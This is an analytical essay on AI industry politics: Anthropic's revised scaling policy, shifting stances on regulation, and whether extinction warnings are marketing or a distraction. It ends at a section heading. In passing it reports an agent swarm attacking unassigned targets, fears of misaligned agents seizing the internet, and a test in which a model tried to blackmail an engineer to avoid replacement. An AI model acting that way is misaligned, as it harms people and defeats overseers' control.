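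Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the largest change. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix explains when Anthropic would still delay. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. The appendix does not promise a delay when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. That is roughly the race that advocates fear, and the case in which the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

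Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the rewrite. Test results were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before they finished. The federal government had done little about safety. One company might also be unable to implement some safeguards planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable states, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". In a statement relayed by Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

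These are real difficulties, and Anthropic deserves some credit for how it handled them. It announced the change, although it says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, which would have kept the promise in name only.

But the explanation depends on a forecast. Anthropic says the danger is that one developer pauses while careless rivals race ahead, and it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was already obvious in 2023 that competitors might not follow, yet the first version allowed for a loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. By 2025 a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. A promise to pause is useful because it binds the company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew this promise before it had ever required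 a pause, on the ground that keeping it would soon put the company at a disadvantage. Changed circumstances partly excuse the withdrawal, but it was still a reversal.

Anthropic has since done more than the new text requires. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He said no incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build its successor, while Anthropic would try out a 14-day version itself. The company asks everyone for more than it will do alone, which is consistent with a sincere belief that racing is dangerous, but also with wanting credit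 for a rule it did not have to follow.

Amodei has also changed his views on slowing down. In his September essay, he says that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told it to attack. Of the changes of position described here, this one has the strongest case for being a response to new circumstances, since both developments are recent and relevant, and outsiders investigated the incident.

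His claim that the risks were still too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for compulsory testing is weaker, because in July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release. Anthropic later objected to SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before a catastrophe, and in 2025 it argued for transparency rules. He did warn the senators that testing methods were immature, so his caution about the details is not new, but he was already asking for the compulsory testing that he now presents as a response to later events.

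### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Critics also say that Anthropic's founders promised not to make the most capable models, or at least not to release them before somebody else had released something as good. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic and whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, understood this to be the company's policy. The writer Gwern Branwen left a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 with the impression that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but sell access only to the second-best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as setting new industry benchmarks.

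Some employees have replied that holding back was a working strategy at the time and never a commitment. Nobody has produced a written promise. The closest public text is a March 2023 statement in which Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had chosen not to release its first model in 2022.

Two people separately forming the same impression is better evidence than one, and Moskovitz had money at stake and therefore reason to listen carefully. Amodei may have been misunderstood, he may have described a plan that he later dropped, or he may have chosen reassuring words because they would mislead, which would be paltering. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, so critics who call it a broken promise claim too much. But Anthropic did change its conduct, and it never clearly announced the change. In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged a "real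 tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Capture or reputation

Most of these episodes are evidence against regulatory capture, though they are often cited as proof of it, at least in the form Marc Andreessen described, where companies seek licences to shut out start-ups. If OpenAI had been doing this, Altman would have welcomed the senators' framework in 2023 and told the Commerce Committee in 2025 that approval before release was more urgent than ever. Kwon would have asked Wiener to keep the parts of SB 1047 that were hardest on rivals that give their models away. Instead, the company opposed the bill, and Altman attacked the idea of prior approval.

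Reputation explains the pattern better. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company earns $10 million worth of goodwill by calling for licences, and that licences would cost it $200 million. When no bill exists, its statement might raise the chance of a licensing law by one percentage point, at an expected cost of $2 million, which is less than the goodwill is worth. When a bill is awaiting the governor's signature, the company's support might raise the chance by 20 points, at an expected cost of $40 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth. The company would then call for rules when no bill exists and fight a bill that is close to becoming law, even if its beliefs hadn't changed.

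If this account is right, companies will praise regulation while it is distant, object once a text contains fines, and prefer promises they can later amend. They will also adjust their tone to their audience. In 2023, as Fortune notes, lawmakers mainly wanted to hear about safety and regulation, and in 2025 they wanted to hear about winning. Altman largely told each group of senators what it wanted to hear.

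The account does not explain why Anthropic spent money and political goodwill on state laws, or why OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law with its outside audits. It also does not show that the speakers are insincere, since a person can be frightened of a technology and still object to the cost of a particular bill. Restraint may not even be costly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced its delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

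Regulatory capture fits one item on the list reasonably well. In 2025 OpenAI asked for pre-emption, which would have replaced state laws with a federal arrangement that suited the companies. This is capture in the broad sense, but OpenAI was asking for less regulation, whereas Andreessen and David Sacks had accused the industry of wanting more.

### Advocates who objected at the time

Advocates outside the companies criticized these inconsistencies at the time, often more harshly than anyone else. Two days after Kwon's letter about SB 1047 became public, the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that there was an actual bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic that summer of using a cynical procedural manoeuvre against the same bill. His institute had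 published the letter that Musk signed and had taken $10 million from Musk in 2015, but in July 2025 it gave xAI a D in its comparison of AI companies' safety practices.

Anthropic has had the same treatment. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that former employee Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

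Altman asked for licences in 2023 and called them disastrous in 2025, but these campaigners did not. A critic who uses his reversal as evidence about PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety is comparing what one speaker said with what another did. OpenAI treated some of these groups as opponents and subpoenaed several of them in 2025.

The companies and the campaigns are not fully separate, because people move between them and some advocates vouched for Anthropic for years. They told worried colleagues to take jobs there and cited the scaling policy as a reason to trust it. Those advocates did not break Anthropic's promise, but they relied on it in public, and a critic can fairly ask what they now think of their assurances.

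## The charge that warnings are marketing or a distraction

Companies that praised regulation and then fought particular bills have also spent years telling the public that their own industry might kill everyone. Businesses seldom say such things, and many critics, often on the left, conclude that the warnings must benefit the companies. Some think the warnings advertise the product, because calling a technology dangerous makes it sound powerful. Others think they draw attention away from present harms such as biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs.

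Critics tend to make both claims at once, although each needs its own evidence. To show that a warning is marketing, a critic needs to know how companies use it and how customers respond. Distraction is an effect that even a sincere warning could have. For example, a retired professor with no financial interest in AI might distract a parliament from deepfakes. A company might also use fear to sell software without drawing attention away from other harms.

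### How a warning could sell a product

Every AI company says that its model is powerful, so customers discount the claim. A company that calls its model frighteningly powerful seems to be admitting something against its own interest, which people tend to believe. Alexander, who rejects the theory that warnings are marketing, fairly summarises it as the idea that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work.

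The companies' conduct makes the theory tempting. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (Talking Points Memo, October 2026), Josh Marshall found it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while warning that it may exterminate everyone within a few years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier complaints of this kind. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use talk of extinction to look safety-conscious.

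But an admission works as an advertising trick only if it seems to hurt the company while doing it little harm, and by September 2026 the harm was not small. Axios described the AI labs as "in full panic" about public opinion, and the worst case as both parties rushing to slow or stop AI. After that month's warnings, Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a race to build a "death machine", and even Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China at AI, said guardrails were needed. A company might still have miscalculated, or thought the sales were worth the trouble.

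The content of a warning is a better clue to whether it is marketing. A company that warns that its model can break into computers is describing an ability that security firms will pay for, but one that warns that its agents attack targets nobody chose is describing a defect. Amodei gave both kinds of warning in his September essay. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His main example was an incident at OpenAI, which a cynic could call an attack on a competitor, but he added that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. The essay's opening forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years is a much better advertisement.

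*Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that doomsday talk also encourages investment. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose (funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion) but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused it. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from alerting regulators to risks. That would be odd for a company that profits from alarm, unless it wanted people to fear AI in general but not hear about its own lapses.

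### Studies and release dates

David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of capturing regulators through fear, and in 2026 he said that the company also times alarming studies to its product releases.

Some of the record fits the charge that warnings are marketing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety report described a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it, and newspapers around the world reported it. A month later, with no new model coming out, Anthropic published a study that found similar behaviour in models from several competitors.

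The overlap also has an innocent explanation. Developers test a model before they release it, and the sensible time to publish the results is when people can start using it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. Releases are also so frequent that coincidences are common. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days and a critic counts any study published within a week of a release as suspicious. That window covers 15 days out of 60, so a quarter of studies would look suspicious even if the company chose their dates at random.

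To support Sacks's claim, someone would have to show that studies, excluding the safety reports that accompany releases, appear near release dates much more often than chance predicts. An email about holding back a finished study until launch day would be stronger evidence.

### The autumn of 2026

The marketing charge became much more prominent after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he anticipated the charge: "This is not a marketing stunt." He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear.

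If Coxon is right, the companies understate the risk in public, which is roughly the opposite of advertising. His account of private conversations is hard to check, but some colleagues supported him openly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, an admission unlikely to have been chosen as marketing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

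Some of what Coxon wrote was more useful to Anthropic's sales staff. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his advice, "do not underestimate the power of this technology", which could be used as advertising. The posts also provoked an online backlash against people who warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, attributes this backlash largely to industry insiders and political groups.

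Amodei's essay, published that weekend, proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier developer, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called the remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. That was a reasonable complaint in September, although Anthropic did delay training its next model in November. Critics can also quote Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

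Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Karpf noted that the company was already boasting of a $30 trillion market and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. It filed to go public on 26 October, about six weeks after the essay.

The dates show that Anthropic had something to gain from looking powerful when Amodei wrote, but not that this was his motive. Going public takes months of preparation, so almost anything Anthropic said in 2026 would have come close to a step in that process. The essay's more immediate causes were Coxon's resignation a few days earlier and the summer's incident at OpenAI. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined in the warnings that same week, and they had no obvious reason to raise Anthropic's share price.

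It is also unclear whether the warnings would raise or lower the share price. An investor who believes them may expect enormous profits, strict regulation, or both. A company planning a share sale would be unlikely to arrange for an employee to resign seven weeks before the filing and accuse it of recklessness. Personal greed also explains the founders' conduct rather poorly, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's coverage of the filing. But Fortune also reports that they keep a narrow majority of the votes on almost everything, so critics who suspect the founders of wanting power can disregard the pledge.

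### Alexander's replies

Alexander published the fullest defence on 15 October, after the essay and before the filing. He argues that AI company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, that experts outside the companies share them, and that a plot to profit from such warnings would be "incredibly dumb". He also points to staff who gave up money so that they could speak.

Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford when he discussed superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, so his worry predates his company. But Alexander overstates the case when he says that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" then. Discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013 is different from predicting that AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

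Amodei's position in 2017, as Alexander reports it, was closer to what he says now. Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organisations would cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. So Amodei was already promoting something like his 2026 plan in 2017, to colleagues who saw no profit in it.

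None of this shows how Anthropic uses the belief today. A man who has been terrified of burglars since childhood might grow up to sell burglar alarms, with leaflets that frighten people into buying them. His childhood diary would prove that his fear is sincere, but a customer would have to compare the leaflets with the burglary figures to find out whether they are fair.

Amodei openly combines his beliefs about AI safety with Anthropic's business aims. He wrote in his September essay that Anthropic wanted to show "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially" and to make AI companies compete on safety. A company can compete on safety only if customers care about danger, so Anthropic's warnings help create demand for its main selling point. Car makers do the same when they advertise crash tests, but their commercial interest isn't evidence that crashes are harmless.

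OpenAI provided an early example of the mixture. In February 2019, when Amodei was its research director, it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Alexander describes Amodei in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release, so he probably believed the warning. The warning also brought GPT-2 far more press coverage than text generators usually got.

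More recently, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January, and complained that sensational social media accounts had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. A company that wanted to be the sensible voice on a frightening subject would have reason to complain about such accounts, whereas one that profited from any fear of AI would not.

### What researchers outside the companies think

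Alexander's evidence about outside experts comes mainly from the 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. Over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* belongs to a series of surveys, begun in 2016, of people who publish at leading AI conferences.

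Grace and colleagues reported that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 researchers' answers to one version of the question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question is also broader than extinction alone because it includes "disempowerment".

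The survey may also overrepresent worried people, who may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI's future. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to come, the typical answer to a similar question was around 50%.

Suppose 15% of researchers reply to a survey and half of them give at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only a fifth of those who don't reply would have done so. The true share would then be about a quarter, half the survey's headline figure. That would still include thousands of worried researchers with no AI company to promote.

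Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part in an earlier round of the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He called such notions a "smokescreen" for more urgent issues. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned, and that at least one survey should ask.

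Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their view is hard to explain as marketing, since most of them have nothing to sell.

Alexander claims that company staff are "no more likely" to raise the alarm than outsiders, but he supports this with a list of examples rather than a comparison of the two groups. Some of the outsiders he lists were also recently insiders, including Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023. Marshall writes that the same intellectual circles, among them effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good), are everywhere both in AI companies and among the people sounding the alarm. People who learned a belief from the same friends are not independent witnesses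 to it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger. But their shared background also explains the warnings without any sales plan, which makes the marketing theory less necessary.

Alexander says that Coxon "likely" gave up millions of dollars in equity. Start-up employees usually own none of their shares until they have stayed a year, so after four months Coxon probably lost shares he expected to receive rather than shares he already owned. Leaving just before a public offering was still expensive, which is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said but much weaker evidence about the executives he left behind.

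### The case for distraction

The best recent version of the distraction claim is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic, directing attention to future harms rather than casting doubt on present ones.

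His evidence concerns officials. Government documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 discussed problems such as discrimination but not the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI executives had signed that May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

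The vocabulary did change, but the last step of the argument is doubtful. The EU's 2024 Act kept its rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing and added duties for the most capable models. The Commission's main proposal to loosen and delay the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated purpose was to make European business more competitive. The comparison with tobacco also fits poorly, because "more research is needed" is an argument for waiting, whereas a company's warning that its next product might kill everyone gives regulators a reason to ban it.

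Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and used it, rather than agreeing on a strategy at a secret meeting. That would be opportunism in the ordinary sense, even if they believed the story. A writer in Undark suggested a similar motive, that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs AI's makers far less than dealing with immediate harms.

Other critics object to the warnings without alleging a motive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that a focus on existential threats takes attention away from what matters now. *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a discussion of how officials should assess such risks. Some AI executives, including Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained in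 2023 that speculative threats were crowding out nearer ones. Their complaints suggest that talk of extinction did not suit every AI company.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups differed in content but not tone.

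Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
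| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and some would otherwise seem to be confirmed by chance. The usual cut-off is 0.05.

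Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction from distraction, though only one of those is statistically reliable. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just misses the cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is consistent with a fall of at most roughly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The paper's title slightly overstates its results, but any distraction of this kind is probably small.

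As intended, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction-level harm, by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third experiment still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every problem a nine, whereas a legislature has to choose which problems to debate. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

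### Attention, money and legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues use an analysis of the period after spring 2023, when the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement put extinction risk in the news. The analysis is by somebody in AI governance who is closer to the camp that warns of extinction, and one of Swoboda's coauthors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. It found that Google searches for AI ethics and for several present harms had grown. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of ordinary variation, searches about copyright fell by an estimated 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

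The estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year so full of AI news. The grants are easier to interpret. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But foundations plan well ahead, so a slow loss of interest would not have shown up by then.

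Experts who worry about catastrophe do not seem to neglect present harms either. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put false information among the five most severe risks of the next five years, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They assigned much of the responsibility to AI developers.

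The evidence about governments is more mixed. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophic risks. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling problems such as bias, though a critic could reply that those bodies didn't get a summit with heads of government.

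AI's present harms were still a political issue in September 2026, after three years of warnings. Axios observed that until Coxon resigned, much of the backlash against AI had concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centres, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

Such briefings take time away from present harms only if that time would otherwise have gone to them. Suppose a committee holds two hearings a year on AI, both about present harms. After an alarm about extinction it holds five, two of them about extinction. Present harms now get 60% of the AI hearings instead of all of them, but they get three hearings instead of two. If the committee had room for only two hearings and gave one to extinction, present harms would lose half their time. Swoboda and colleagues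 accept that some trade-offs of this sort are possible. Committees publish their schedules, so either side could count the hearings on each topic.

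## The charge that advocates swapped extinction for jobs and children

Andrew Ng complains that AI safety advocates now talk about present harms, which is what critics who call extinction a distraction want them to do. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he wrote that warnings of extinction had largely failed and that the "anti-AI coalition" was looking for arguments that would work better. Of all the accusations against advocates, this one comes closest to bait-and-switch in the retail sense. In this account, campaigners advertise protection for jobs and children, and the public gets the limits on AI development that the campaigners wanted all along.

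Ng says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to organisations that are "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He was referring to a "large study" by a "UK group", which he learned about from the newsletter *AI Panic*. By his account, messages about extinction did badly in the study, while those about warfare and environmental damage did better. He added that job loss and harm to children also move people to act.

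Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who writes *AI Panic*, has followed such tests since 2023. According to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, her post on a study of which AI harms mobilise the public begins by describing "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging" after years in which stories about extinction failed to resonate.

The extinction warning has not failed as completely as Ng and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2024* that the panic about AI had peaked and then fallen, which was a fair description of a year that ended with SB 1047 vetoed. But six months after Ng's letter, Jacob Coxon's warning reached a mass audience. Reaching that audience doesn't show that people will act, though, and the tests that Ng and Weiss-Blatt cite are mostly meant to measure willingness to act.

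### The tests of 2023

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt published two long posts on "the AI panic campaign", which Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises. The posts describe how the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory used surveys to find out which stories best convince people that AI could cause human extinction. The groups broke down the answers by age, gender and politics. For example, the phrase "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Weiss-Blatt believed that the groups wanted to create a sense of imminent threat to win support for a moratorium.

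The Campaign for AI Safety was open about this. In 2023 its organiser told supporters that he was testing messages for a handbook on how to communicate extinction risk and call for a moratorium, and he invited them to contribute stories for the next survey. The campaign was also tiny. It tested billboard designs, ran a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia, and at one point had about $2,000 in its account.

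The Existential Risk Observatory studied the effect of news articles and videos. In its follow-up study, participants rated their concern about extinction from AI on a scale of 0 to 10 before and after seeing an item.

These tests are poor evidence for the charge Ng made three years later, because both groups were looking for better ways to talk about extinction rather than a substitute for it. A voter who responded to the words "dangerous AI" learned what the campaign feared and what it wanted done. Using different adjectives for Republicans and Democrats may be distasteful, but both adjectives described what the campaign feared. Some advocates were, however, already choosing their words by survey in 2023, so the later tests were not a sudden change of method.

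Weiss-Blatt's other writing from the period also supports the charge. In Techdirt's *2023*, she wrote that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into AI risk while leaving out nearer concerns such as the labour market, fairness and privacy. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes one type of campaigner as believing that AI will wipe out humanity and that "all resources should be focused on that". If this description is accurate, campaigners of this type who later talk about jobs have either changed their minds about what matters or switched to jobs because it is a more useful argument.

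### Eighteen messages on six themes

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published four months before Ng's letter, is the document that best fits his suspicion. In it, Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) set out to learn which arguments would make Americans act on AI, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

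They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Researchers like this method, called best-worst or maximum difference scaling, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly, whereas having to choose makes them reveal which they prefer.

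Each question showed four messages, so each person saw 60, counting repeats, and each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by its appearances. For example, a message about jobs that appeared 3,500 times and got 1,225 best votes and 525 worst votes (invented figures) would score +0.2. A message picked as worst more often than best would have a negative score.

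Messages on jobs came first, followed by those on children. Those on weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive, and extinction had the lowest average.

The ranking is believable, but the method limits what the ranking can show. Every best vote comes with a worst vote, so the scores of all the messages must average about zero. One theme would have finished first and another last even if all 18 messages had made people keener to act, or none had. The survey also recorded which messages people preferred, not whether they signed petitions. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average a lot. Without the one about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about zero.

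The paper's abstract calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results section ranks it worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The jobs theme also had a weakness. People in focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

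Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons why messages about extinction are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations, and the first is hard to square with the finding that messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about inequality. So messages about catastrophe can persuade, at least when they involve weapons people have already heard of. About 60% of the public also tell pollsters they worry about losing control of AI, roughly the same share as worry about its effect on jobs (57% in Seismic's own survey of five countries). Many people appear to share the concern about losing control, even if it is not their main one.

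### From a finding to a strategy

Finding that jobs persuade better than extinction doesn't amount to a plan to deceive anybody, but Trippenbach and colleagues also propose a campaign strategy. They open their paper with catastrophic damage, loss of control and extinction, and say that policies are needed to reduce these risks. They then argue that talking about extinction won't build the necessary movement, and recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks. In a footnote, they tell fellow members of the AI safety community, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger."

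Four people who care about extinction recommend that campaigners talk to the public about something else. Ng can fairly cite this as evidence of a deliberate change of argument. It is weaker evidence of a hidden aim, because the four published their reasoning under their own names and the Centre for Future Generations put a summary on its website. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read either.

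It is also unfair to say that they don't care about the harms they recommend talking about. They discuss work and family life at length and include evidence that doesn't help their case, such as a German study covering 2000 to 2020 that found no sizeable harm to workers' wellbeing from AI.

The paper's advice on stories is harder to defend. The paper discusses Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents sued OpenAI. It explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so the case leads them to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. It then recommends using vivid stories like this to raise public concern, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who followed this advice would be relying on a false impression that the paper itself identifies. Every sentence about Raine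 could be true, but the campaigner would still be paltering unless they also said how rare such cases are. This objection would apply even if the campaigner wanted only safer chatbots.

### The British trial

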